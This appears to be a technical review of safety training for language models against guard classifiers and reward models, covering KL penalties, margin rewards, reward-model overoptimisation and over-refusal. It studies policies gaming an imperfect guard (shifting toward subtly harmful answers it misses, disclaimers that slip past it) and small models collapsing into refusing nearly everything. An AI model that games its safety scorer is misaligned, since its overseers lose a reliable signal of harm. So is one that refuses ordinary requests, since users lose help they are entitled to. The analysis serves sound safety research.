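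When all the rewards in a group are equal, the KL term still pulls the policy back toward the reference model. This pull is weak at β = 0.001, but with the probability reward on Llama it was the only term updating the policy on most harmful-prompt groups.

In practice, training ends long before the policy reaches any of these optima. A run of 300 steps with small updates can move it only a short distance from where it started. If the policy refuses a question 10 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no refusal to reinforce. The learning rate and the number of steps also limit drift, so the effect of β is hard to isolate in an experiment.

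### Two values of β on Llama

Lee and colleagues come closest to testing the KL penalty directly. Besides their main runs with the probability reward at β = 0.001, they trained Llama twice at β = 0.01 and once at β = 0.001 with a higher learning rate. This table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench and the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval. The averages cover the checkpoints at steps 100, 200 and 300.

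| β | Learning rate | Seed | Attack success, final | Attack success, average | Win rate, final | Win rate, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 42 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 43 | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 42 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.227 | 0.328 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 43 | 0.153 | 0.066 | 0.341 | 0.344 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 42 | 0.083 | 0.126 | 0.296 | 0.331 |

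At the final checkpoint, the stronger penalty (β = 0.01) looks better on both measures in both seeds, but the averages support this only for answer quality. When runs are matched by seed and checkpoint, the stronger penalty has a higher win rate in five of six comparisons, though one of those differences is only 0.001. It has a lower attack success rate in three of six, which is no better than chance.

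Runs that let the policy move further from the starting model gave fewer unsafe responses to the kinds of harmful prompt used in training, but this advantage did not carry over reliably to HarmBench. In the second half of training, Qwen3Guard labelled 5.9 per cent of responses to harmful prompts unsafe in both runs at β = 0.01, compared with 3.0 and 4.0 per cent in the main runs at β = 0.001 and 2.5 per cent in the run with the highest learning rate.

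The runs at β = 0.01 also used half the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of β. Drift, measured as the median KL per token at the end of training, was 0.06 at β = 0.01 and between 0.27 and 0.40 at β = 0.001. If that range includes the run with the highest learning rate, as the wording suggests, then raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 changed drift by a factor of at most 1.5. Raising β tenfold and halving the learning rate together changed it by a factor of at least 4.5. This suggests that β mattered more, but the confounded design and only two seeds per setting don't allow a firm conclusion.

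These per-token figures add up over a response, so in a 200-token answer 0.06 comes to 12 nats and 0.3 comes to 60. Restricting the reference model to safe responses would require a KL divergence of at most 6.9 nats, even for the prompt on which it almost always gives a harmful answer. Most of the drift at β = 0.001 was therefore probably unnecessary for safety, and it was large enough that the policy could have become worse in other ways.

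Every win rate in the table is below 0.5, so the judge preferred the starting model's everyday answers to those of every checkpoint, including the ones trained with the stronger penalty. The theory allows a model to stay helpful without a separate reward for helpfulness, but the models in these runs became less helpful. One plausible reason is that even β = 0.01 is a very weak penalty once GRPO has rescaled the rewards. Nobody appears to have published a guard-only run with a penalty strong enough to test the idea properly, so the failure may be due to the settings rather than to guard-only training itself.

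### The missing β in Boundary Guidance

It is unclear whether Ball and Haupt used a KL penalty in their guard-only experiments, which are central to the wider question. They list training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of responses per prompt, but don't give β for the GRPO runs. They say they used the TRL library's default parameters but don't give its version. The default β in TRL's GRPO trainer was originally 0.04 and later became zero. With β at zero, the library does not load the reference model.

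If β was zero, the objective did nothing to keep the policy close to the starting model. Any helpfulness that the larger models kept would have to be due to the short training (a single pass over 7,880 prompts), the small adapter and the clipping of each update. If β was 0.04, the nominal penalty was forty times as strong as in the main runs by Lee and colleagues. The two studies can't be compared on this point until the value of β is known. Ball and Haupt also ran PPO with a listed KL coefficient of 0.05, so that run may differ from the others in its KL penalty as well as its algorithm.

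The penalty also affects how to interpret the margin reward, |*p* − 0.5|. At the optimum, clearly harmful and clearly safe responses with the same margin keep the relative proportions they had under the reference model. A starting model that usually refuses harmful requests would therefore keep refusing them, while one that usually complies would keep complying, more blatantly. With β at zero, the objective scores the two outcomes equally, and chance in the early updates could determine which one the model learns.

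### Do harmful prompts use up the KL budget of harmless ones?

Most safety training mixes harmful and harmless prompts, and according to one account, the KL penalty causes over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to consider harmful interpretations of a prompt before settling on a safe answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the harmfulness of the reasoning, capped at 0.3, plus the safety of the final answer, both scored by a moderation classifier. On harmless prompts, the reward was a helpfulness score averaged from a preference-trained reward model and an LLM judge. They set the KL coefficient, β, to 0.001.

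The safety of the answers levelled off early, but the reasoning on harmful prompts kept getting more harmful. The change spread to harmless prompts, where the reasoning also became more harmful and the answers less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute this to a shared KL budget. In their view, the policy can move only a limited distance from the reference model, and the unfinished objective on harmful prompts used up the distance needed for harmless prompts.

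Their training curves do show the spread, but the explanation does not follow from the objective they optimised. With a fixed β, every nat of divergence carries the same penalty, and the optimum for each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. Drift on a harmful request therefore doesn't increase the penalty for drift on a cooking question. Prompts share a budget only if training keeps the *total* divergence below some limit, so that more drift on one prompt leaves less room for drift on another. The simpler explanation is that the same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update that changes the first tends to change the second, which could happen even without a KL penalty.

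An experiment with separate values of β for harmful and harmless prompts could distinguish between these explanations. Kim and Kumar instead rewarded the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens separately, and updated only on responses where the answer still carried a signal. Their model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.910 for a model trained on the sum of the two rewards and 0.892 for one rewarded only for its answer. The summed reward should have suffered most from a depleted budget, yet it still produced a better balance than the answer-only reward.

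Whichever explanation is right, the practical worry is that training a policy on harmful prompts also changes its responses to harmless ones. The KL penalty does not confine the change to the cases the reward targets.

### A reward that moves with the policy

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models for safety without a guard, reward model or labels. They first measured the entropy of four chat models' next-token predictions in responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.48 per token in its safe responses and 1.16 in its harmful ones, and the other three models also had lower entropy in their safe responses. Shen and colleagues therefore used negative entropy as the reward in GRPO with a KL penalty, on 15,000 unlabelled prompts.

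The share of attacks that Llama resisted, across 20 kinds of jailbreak, rose from 84.3 to 99.1 per cent, and it won 51.9 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons against the starting model. A baseline trained with a preference-trained reward model resisted 87.8 per cent of attacks and won 52.4 per cent of comparisons. The main results include no test of over-refusal, an important omission because a reward for confident responses favours stock refusals.

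Their sweep of β from 0.0001 to 0.01 covers the range that matters for guard-only training, but it is weak evidence about that setting because it used an entropy reward. A guard gives the same response the same score at every step, while the entropy reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. The policy can therefore raise its reward just by making the responses it already writes more probable, and those probabilities then feed into the next round of rewards. The formula for π* assumes a fixed reward, so it does not hold in this case. A β that keeps this feedback loop stable may be too high or too low for a guard's fixed scores.

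### The same distance can do different damage

Sabbaghi and colleagues provide evidence that KL does not measure how much a model has lost, although researchers often report it as if it did. They studied a later stage, fine-tuning after safety training. They trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 models for safety on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and tracked how the safety reward fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions.

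Their method, FRPO, prepares for that later drift. It asks how low the expected reward could fall if someone moved the policy by a limited KL distance in the worst possible direction. The worst case turns out to be the optimum from earlier with the sign of the reward reversed:

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(-r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

A smaller λ protects against larger changes to the policy from later fine-tuning. Training against the worst such change means maximising $-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\lambda}]$ for each prompt, which for large λ is approximately the mean reward minus its variance divided by 2λ. A policy whose responses are all fairly safe scores higher on this objective than one with the same mean reward and a few very unsafe responses, because later fine-tuning could make those few more common.

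Early in fine-tuning, the models trained with ordinary GRPO had a higher safety reward than the FRPO models, but they fell behind as their KL from the starting point grew. Two models at the same KL from their starting points had therefore kept different amounts of safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw FRPO's advantage across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and adapter. They also found that lowering β during safety training let FRPO find solutions that survived later fine-tuning better, so a stronger KL penalty at that stage is not always safer.

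In the same experiments, the helpfulness reward nearly collapsed once the KL reached about 0.3 per token. The Llama policies that Lee and colleagues trained at β = 0.001 ended with a KL of 0.27 to 0.40 and still won between 23 and 34 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, which is a clear loss but hardly a collapse. The two studies measure different things on different models, so 0.3 is not a general threshold, and a developer who monitors KL still has to test the answers directly.

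### Errors in the score

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it contains no information about which responses are harmful. For example, a reference model might respond to a harmful request with an obviously harmful answer 60 per cent of the time, a subtly harmful one 10 per cent of the time and a refusal 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the guard gives the obviously harmful answer a *p* of 0.95 and the other two 0.02 each. With the reward 1 − *p* and β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost never gives the obviously harmful answer. The other two responses keep their ratio of one to three, so the policy gives the subtly harmful answer 25 per cent of the time.

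Total harm has fallen from 70 to 25 per cent, but the kind of harm that the guard misses has become two and a half times as common. This happened even though the penalty was fairly strong and the policy found no new way to get past the guard. If the guard scored the subtle answer 0.01 higher than the refusal, then at β = 0.001 the policy would give the subtle answer nearly every time.

In the classic experiment on this problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty raised the smaller model's score at a given distance but brought no measurable gain in the true score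 at that distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. All the scorers were trained on preferences, and the researchers cautioned that the result could depend on their settings. The same logic applies to a guard, though, because stopping early does not correct a wrong score.

The two types of scorer differ in one kind of failure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso consider rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extremely high scores are rare but not exponentially rare. If a policy moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of its probability onto responses with a mistaken reward of $R$, its average reward rises by about $\varepsilon R$ and its KL divergence by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the logarithm of how rare those responses were. With a heavy tail, $R$ grows faster than that logarithm, so a larger $R$ and a smaller $\varepsilon$ can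 make the average reward arbitrarily high and the KL divergence arbitrarily small. The policy's responses are otherwise unchanged and no better than before, and no positive $\beta$ prevents this.

A reward model's scores are unbounded, so its errors could be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested some open reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed, so the danger may be uncommon in practice. The reward 1 − *p* cannot exceed one, which rules the danger out. Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a divergence of *K* nats can raise the average of a reward between zero and one by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 nats can add at most 0.1.

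The logarithmic reward log(1 − *p*) has a long tail only on the negative side. Its maximum is zero, so no response can earn an extremely high score, but one confident false alarm can nearly eliminate a good response. Suppose the guard mistakenly gives a useful answer *p* = 0.999. At β = 1, the answer's weight relative to an answer at *p* = 0 falls to a thousandth of its original value. With 1 − *p* as the reward and the same β, it would fall to 37 per cent. The logarithmic reward needs a cap on *p* anyway, and that cap limits the damage.

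A bounded reward does not limit how harmful a reply can be. The guard can give a score of 0.98 to both a mildly rude reply and working instructions for a poison, in which case the reward does not favor the rude reply. The KL penalty's only protection is then to keep the probabilities of the two replies in the same ratio as in the reference model.

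## Classifier alone, reward model alone, and both together: a direct comparison

Ball and Haupt trained the same four chat models on a guard model's output alone, on a reward model's score alone, and on the sum of the two. Their ICML 2026 paper comes closer than any other work discussed so far to directly testing whether harmlessness training needs a preference-trained reward model. On two of the four models, the guard alone did as well as the reward model alone. On the smallest model, training with the guard alone produced a policy that refused nearly everything.

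### Why the theory includes a reward model

Ball and Haupt optimise the policy and its filter as one system. Training can therefore improve the system by making the policy's text easier for the filter to judge, even if the text is no safer.

The filter can make two kinds of mistake: it can show an unsafe response or block a safe one. Suppose each mistake costs 1, and suppose the guard is calibrated, so that a response with unsafe probability *p* really is unsafe with probability *p*. Showing the response then costs *p* on average, and blocking it costs 1 − *p*. The best filter takes the cheaper option, which puts the cutoff at 0.5 and gives the system a value of

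$$V(p) = -\min(p,\, 1-p) = |p - 0.5| - 0.5$$

This is the margin reward, apart from the constant, which GRPO ignores. Under these assumptions, a policy trained on the margin reward learns to minimise the filter's expected mistakes. Ball and Haupt's theorem rests on weaker assumptions but gives a weaker guarantee, because it allows the system's value to stay flat for some distance on either side of the cutoff.

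The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. If showing an unsafe response is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the expected loss from showing a response is 9*p*, and the best cutoff is 0.1. For responses with *p* between 0.1 and 0.5, the margin reward then rises as the system's expected loss rises. Lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the reward from 0 to 0.4 but also raises the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.9, because the filter is now blocking text that is probably safe. A developer could avoid this by centring the margin on the filter's actual cutoff.

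Counting mistakes also ignores whether an answer is useful, since a clear explanation and a needless refusal can earn the same margin. The full reward therefore adds a reward model's score, $u$:

$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |p - 0.5|$$

In theory the reward model is necessary. The guard-only experiment removes $u$ to find out whether it is necessary in practice.

### Models, prompts and grading

The four starting models are the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The guard is Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters. The reward model comes from a series that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained it on 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators checked an initial portion of the pool, and language models guided by their labels helped curate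 the rest.

Liu and colleagues designed these reward models for general use and tested them on safety as well as on correctness and human preference. The experiment therefore compares two scorers that have both learned something about harm, rather than a safety score with a helpfulness score. A policy trained on the reward model alone should also become less harmful.

The dataset contains 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 benign questions and 880 openly harmful requests. Each run makes one pass over its training prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt and updating a small adapter on a compressed copy of the model. Responses are limited to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, which is enough for a model to refuse or begin to comply but not to write a full set of instructions. The results are therefore weak evidence about long answers, where harmful detail may appear late and a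 useful answer needs more words.

GPT-4.1 grades each response for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and for harmfulness, from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high). A helpfulness score of 1 means an outright refusal or an irrelevant answer, 2 a response that gives no direct help but educates the user about safety, 3 a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 a full answer. A response that the filter blocks scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmfulness. The averages weight each type of prompt by its share of the dataset, so jailbreak attempts account for about half the weight in every average, a far larger share than most chatbots would receive.

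### Four models, three rewards

Each cell gives helpfulness first and harmfulness second.

| Model | Before training | Guard only | Reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 2.26 / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.66 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 |

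On Qwen 7B and 14B, guard-only and reward-model-only training finish within 0.01 of each other on both scales. For these two models, GPT-4.1's scores show no benefit from using a reward model trained on 26 million preference comparisons instead of Llama Guard 2.

Gemma is the best case for the guard. Training with the guard alone cut its harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.01, while training with the reward model alone raised it to 0.11. The two trained models were almost equally helpful. A general reward model scores responses on many qualities besides safety, and rewarding some of those qualities may have made an already fairly safe model more harmful.

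The smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, gives the strongest evidence for using a reward model. Training with the reward model alone made it more helpful and less harmful. Training with the safety classifier alone nearly eliminated harm but cut helpfulness from 2.13 to 1.40. Ball and Haupt read the responses and found that almost all were refusals. They suggest that Qwen 0.5B lacked the capacity to optimise the reward.

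That explanation is doubtful, because a stock refusal earns almost the maximum margin. The small model seems to have optimised its reward very well. Refusing could also raise its reward more, since the filter blocked 178 of its responses before training, compared with 88 for Qwen 7B and 33 for Qwen 14B. The larger models already answered most questions in a way the guard confidently passed, so their reward had less room to increase.

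Ball and Haupt ran each setting only once, so their statistical tests, which compare scores prompt by prompt, account for chance in the choice of prompts but not in training. Lee and colleagues' two Llama seeds ended far apart, so a second run could plausibly shrink or even reverse the 0.10 gap on Gemma. The 0.73 loss on the smallest model is harder to attribute to chance, but one run isn't enough to tell how often such a collapse happens.

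### What the guard adds to a reward model

The last two columns of the table matter most to a developer who already has a reward model. Adding the guard's margin to the reward model's score helped one of the four models, Gemma, where harmfulness fell from 0.11 to 0.04. It made no clear difference on Qwen 7B. On Qwen 14B it lowered helpfulness by 0.08 points without a significant gain in safety, and on Qwen 0.5B helpfulness and harmfulness both got slightly worse.

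Ball and Haupt conclude that the margin reward drives the improvements in the larger models. Their guard-only runs show that it can produce these improvements. But on Qwen 7B and 14B, the reward model alone produced the same improvements, so the improvements in the combined runs can't be attributed to the margin.

Ball and Haupt added the two scores without rescaling them, so their result may not be a fair test of the combination. The guard's term lies between 0 and 0.5, so its standard deviation within a group of eight responses can't exceed 0.25. If the reward model's scores for the same group have a standard deviation of 2, they largely determine which responses the update favours. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't change the relative influence of the two scores.

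A further run on Qwen 7B gave the guard twice the weight. Helpfulness changed by 0.01 and harmfulness barely changed. The reward model may have dominated the sum at both weights, or both scores may have been higher for much the same responses from this model. Putting the scores on a common scale before adding them would help to separate these explanations.

### Results by type of prompt

The averages hide different effects on different prompts. This table gives the changes under guard-only training, again with helpfulness first.

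| Model | Benign | Openly harmful | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −1.90 / −0.02 | −0.52 / −0.34 | +0.10 / −0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.06 / 0.00 | −0.18 / −0.30 | +0.06 / −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.06 / 0.00 | −0.11 / −0.06 | +0.06 / −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.04 / 0.00 | −0.15 / −0.20 | +0.08 / −0.14 |

On benign questions, the smallest model's helpfulness fell from 3.14 to 1.24, close to the minimum of 1. The average of 1.40 in the main table therefore overstates how helpful this policy would be to ordinary users.

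The three larger models became slightly more helpful on benign questions, which is the most encouraging result for guard-only training, but the filter could account for all of this small gain. A good answer that scores 3.6 when shown scores 1 when blocked, so if another 2.3 per cent of these answers passed the filter, the average would rise by 0.06. The scale is also too coarse to register much decline in quality. Two answers can both earn a 4 and still differ enough to decide a pairwise comparison, the kind of test that Lee and colleagues' trained policies mostly lost.

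The training is partly meant to lower helpfulness on openly harmful requests, because a complete answer to a dangerous request can score 4 for helpfulness. Higher helpfulness on jailbreak attempts is also hard to interpret, since even the collapsed 0.5B model gained 0.10 there. If the filter would have blocked a harmful answer and the policy learns to give a refusal with some safety advice instead, the helpfulness score rises from 1 to 2, although the user still doesn't get what they asked for.

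Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method's success depends on the mix of prompts a deployer receives. For Qwen 7B, helpfulness rises by 0.06 on benign and jailbreak prompts and falls by 0.18 on openly harmful ones. The average change would be zero if a quarter of prompts were openly harmful, whereas 11 per cent are in the dataset.

Splitting the combined runs in the same way shows what the reward model contributed. On Qwen 0.5B, adding it to the guard cut the loss of helpfulness on benign requests from 1.90 points to 0.18. On Qwen 14B, the largest model, it made the policy more cautious, even though its role in the theory is to represent usefulness. Helpfulness on openly harmful requests fell by 0.33, more than twice the fall under the guard alone, and harmfulness fell by 0.27 instead of 0.20.

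### Behaviour behind the filter

A refusal and a blocked bomb recipe get the same scores, so the results can't show how much harmful text the trained policies write before filtering. This matters more for the margin reward than it would for 1 − *p*, because the margin also rewards blatantly harmful text.

After guard-only training, the three larger models averaged between 2.48 and 2.74 for helpfulness on openly harmful requests. If the filter were blocking most of their responses, those averages would be much closer to 1, so the models more likely gave partial answers or safe alternatives. But even a modest share of blocked harmful text would matter to a developer who releases the weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

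Ball and Haupt train against Llama Guard 2 and use the same model as the filter in evaluation. They leave the effect of switching to a different classifier at deployment to future work. Switching could also cause problems, because a policy may have learned to stay away from Llama Guard 2's cutoff while still writing text close to a different classifier's cutoff.

### Rewarding blatant harm on harmful prompts

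The prompt-aware reward changes direction depending on the prompt, and it rewards a higher *p* on harmful prompts. It tests what happens when a policy is trained to rely on the filter. Helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 in all four models. Harmfulness rose by 0.10 on Qwen 7B, 0.09 on Gemma and 0.13 on Qwen 14B, and stayed the same on Qwen 0.5B. Much of the helpfulness was lost because the filter blocked more responses than before, 305 instead of 33 for Qwen 14B and 360 instead of 88 for Qwen 7B. The losses were concentrated on jailbreak prompts, where the three larger models each lost about half a point.

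Llama Guard 2 missed some harmful responses even though the training pushed the policy to make them obvious. One response it missed, from Qwen 14B, apologised for having to provide the information, then offered to list illegal online communities and explain how to join them anonymously. Another cheerfully gave tips for cheating in a mathematics exam and added that cheating is wrong. Apologies and disclaimers may make Llama Guard 2 more likely to classify harmful text as safe, but two examples can't establish that.

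Ball and Haupt tested only one prompt-aware reward, and it rewarded unsafe text on exactly the prompts where such text is most dangerous. Their experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that prompt-aware rewards hurt the system. A different prompt-aware reward, used by Lee and colleagues, made both of their models less harmful.

### Smaller guards

Ball and Haupt repeated the guard-only run on Qwen 7B with two smaller classifiers.

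| Guard | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.03 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 2.99 / 0.46 | 2.10 / 0.11 |
| Granite Guardian HAP, 125M | 3.02 / 0.50 | 2.71 / 0.14 |

Both smaller guards reduced harmfulness more than Llama Guard 2 did, but only because it was much higher to begin with. The remaining harmfulness was about four times as high as with Llama Guard 2, and helpfulness dropped by 0.89 with ShieldGemma and 0.31 with Granite Guardian, a toxicity classifier from IBM.

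The starting scores all come from the same untrained model, so the differences presumably reflect how much each filter blocks. Replacing the Granite filter with Llama Guard 2 lowers harmfulness from 0.50 to 0.19 without any training. Training against Granite gets the system to 2.71 and 0.14, close to the 2.72 and 0.19 of the untrained model behind Llama Guard 2. A developer with a weak filter could therefore get most of the benefit of training by switching to a better filter.

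Ball and Haupt infer that the method works only if the guard is powerful enough. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because the guard with 2 billion parameters reduced helpfulness nearly three times as much as the one with 125 million. ShieldGemma may not be the weaker classifier, either. *ShieldGemma* (2024), a report by a team at Google, gives the 2B model an F1 of 0.81 on a moderation benchmark from OpenAI, against 0.76 for Llama Guard 2, and 0.70 against 0.47 on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxicity. These scores come from the guard's own developers, and neither benchmark tests the classification of chatbot responses, which the reward relies on.

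The cutoff might matter more than overall accuracy. Google's team reports F1 at ShieldGemma's best cutoff, whereas the margin reward fixes the cutoff at 0.5. A guard can rank responses well but still put the boundary between safe and unsafe in the wrong place. The margin reward would then push the policy away from an arbitrary score. Nobody has tested this explanation, but rerunning the experiment with the margin centred on ShieldGemma's best cutoff would take few resources.

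*ShieldGemma* used the same quantity, the distance of a probability from 0.5, to choose which examples to send to human raters. It favoured examples with the smallest margin, where an earlier model was least certain, but also kept 10 per cent of the high-margin examples in case that model was confidently wrong. The margin reward has no comparable check, and is highest for responses on which the guard is most confident, whether or not the guard is right.

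Llama Guard 3, the successor to Llama Guard 2, outperforms it and raises fewer false alarms in test results reproduced on Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Fewer false alarms might reduce the loss of helpfulness, because the policy would have less incentive to avoid harmless topics that sound alarming, but the newer guard would still give a refusal nearly the maximum score.

### Longer prompts and a different algorithm

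In another guard-only run on Qwen 7B, Ball and Haupt added 1,970 prompts from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia passages. Helpfulness rose from 2.94 to 3.01, a larger gain than in the original run. Harmfulness fell from 0.16 to 0.05, compared with 0.19 to 0.03 in the original run.

The added questions are mostly harmless and make up a fifth of the enlarged dataset, so they should have lowered average harmfulness. If they contributed no harm, the trained model's harmfulness on the original prompts was about 0.06, twice its level in the first run. Ball and Haupt suggest that longer prompts made the training signal for harmlessness less stable. With only one run of each, a difference this small could equally well be due to chance.

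The long prompts may have been truncated during training. They contain up to 1,000 words, but the listed settings cap prompts at 512 tokens, which is fewer than 400 words of ordinary English. If that cap applied here, the policy often saw only part of the supporting text. Either way, the run tests long questions with short answers, so evidence on long answers is still lacking.

Replacing GRPO with PPO removed most of the reduction in harmfulness. Guard-only training with PPO left Qwen 7B at 2.68 for helpfulness and 0.16 for harmfulness, neither clearly different from its starting scores of 2.72 and 0.19. GRPO had reduced harmfulness to 0.03 with the same guard and learning rate.

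One possible reason is that PPO lacks GRPO's rescaling within groups, which amplifies small differences in the margin. Another is that PPO has to learn a value model during a single short pass over the data. The KL penalty may also have been stronger in the PPO run than in the GRPO runs. A single PPO configuration isn't enough to show that the algorithm is unsuitable, but the guard-only results may not carry over to PPO.

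### A second judge

Ball and Haupt also had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the starting models and the guard-only policies. Gemini's grades weaken the case for the guard more than any other result in the paper.

| Model | Before training | Guard only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.37 / 0.85 | 1.53 / 0.31 | −0.84 / −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.03 / 0.47 | 2.79 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.96 / 0.25 | 2.76 / 0.01 | −0.20 / −0.24 |
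| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.22 / 0.12 | 2.37 / 0.08 | +0.15 / −0.04 |

Harmfulness fell in every model by both judges' scores, but the judges differed on helpfulness. GPT-4.1's scores showed small gains in helpfulness on Qwen 7B and Gemma, while Gemini's showed losses five to eight times as large as those gains. With Gemini as the judge, guard-only training improved both harmlessness and helpfulness only on Qwen 14B.

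The Qwen 14B scores are strange. Gemini rates the starting model as less helpful than the 0.5B version, while GPT-4.1 rates it as the most helpful of the four starting models. Gemini also gives the other three starting models harmfulness scores two to four times as high as GPT-4.1 does, but gives Qwen 14B a slightly lower one. Something other than Gemini's general standards seems to have affected the Qwen 14B scores, and the paper doesn't explain what. The only improvement that appears under both judges therefore depends on the least consistent scores in the table.

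Ball and Haupt did not publish Gemini's scores for the policies trained on the reward model. If Gemini's scores for those policies were also lower, the guard and the reward model could still be equally good on Qwen 7B. If they were not, the reward model preserved some helpfulness that GPT-4.1's scores did not reflect. The close match between the two rewards in the main results is based on GPT-4.1's scores alone.

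### The missing comparison with 1 − *p*

The natural baseline for the margin reward is a policy trained on 1 − *p*, which only learns to avoid the filter. Ball and Haupt did not train one, so their experiments show that a guard-only reward can work with a filter in place, but not whether it works because of the margin.

The two rewards may have had nearly the same effect for most of training. When *p* is below 0.5, the margin equals 0.5 − *p*, which differs from 1 − *p* only by a constant. If all eight responses to a prompt fall below the cutoff, GRPO therefore computes identical advantages from either reward. The advantages differ only when at least one response is above the cutoff, and if all eight are above it, the two rewards push the policy in opposite directions.

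The filter blocked few of the larger Qwen and Gemma models' responses even before training, so many groups probably lay entirely below the cutoff. For these models, 1 − *p* would therefore probably have given similar results. It would also have avoided rewarding blatant harm in the remaining groups, but would have lost whatever benefit the filter gets from text that is easier to catch.

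## Refusal under safety-only training, and what a reward model adds

A guard model rates a refusal as safe whatever the prompt, so a policy that refuses everything earns almost the maximum guard-only reward. Ball and Haupt's 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to do this. A 4-billion-parameter policy that the Qwen team trained against the team's own guard did the same, at least on jailbreak-style prompts. The Qwen experiment also shows what changes when a reward model is added to the guard.

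### How training arrives at refusal

A model can respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing. Asked how to break into a house, it can explain how burglars usually get in and how to stop them, and a guard may well pass that answer. But careful answers like this come closer to forbidden material than refusals do, so the guard flags some of them. Suppose a group of eight responses contains three refusals and five careful answers, and the guard flags one of the careful answers. With a 0/1 reward, GRPO gives the flagged answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven responses +0.38 each. The refusals average +0.38 and the careful answers −0.23, so the policy moves toward refusing even though the guard passed four of the five careful answers.

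Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, point out that refusing every prompt may also be easier to learn than suiting the answer to each one. They add that a safety score alone would reward two other shortcuts, which are giving a blank reply and giving an irrelevant one, such as answering a question about Molotov cocktails with "Cocktails are sweet".

A policy that learns to refuse harmful prompts can start refusing harmless ones too, and the guard can't correct those refusals. Once the policy refuses a harmless prompt in all eight samples, a reward model can't easily correct this either, because it has only refusals to rank.

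### The experiment on Qwen3-4B

Qwen3-4B can answer directly (non-thinking mode) or write out its reasoning first (thinking mode). To train it for safety, the Qwen team used only prompts from WildJailbreak's two harmful categories, plain harmful requests and harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. The team trained the model with GSPO, which compares responses within a group as GRPO does but clips the update for a whole response at a time.

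The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. The guard-only reward is a 0/1 verdict from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on the reasoning $t$ and the final response $y$:

$$r_{\text{guard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the guard labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ "safe"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response that the guard calls "controversial" earns nothing, which makes careful answers riskier for the policy and refusals more attractive.

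The hybrid reward brings in $h$, a helpfulness score from WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a preference-trained reward model:

$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the policy gives four responses to a harmful prompt: a harmful answer with $h = 3$, a refusal with $h = 1$, and two safe alternatives with $h = 2$ and $h = 4$. Their hybrid rewards are −10, −5, 2 and 4, which give advantages of about −1.39, −0.49, +0.76 and +1.12. The update discourages the refusal, though less than the harmful answer. With the guard-only reward, the advantages are about −1.73 for the harmful answer and +0.58 for each of the other three, so the update encourages the refusal as much as the best alternative.

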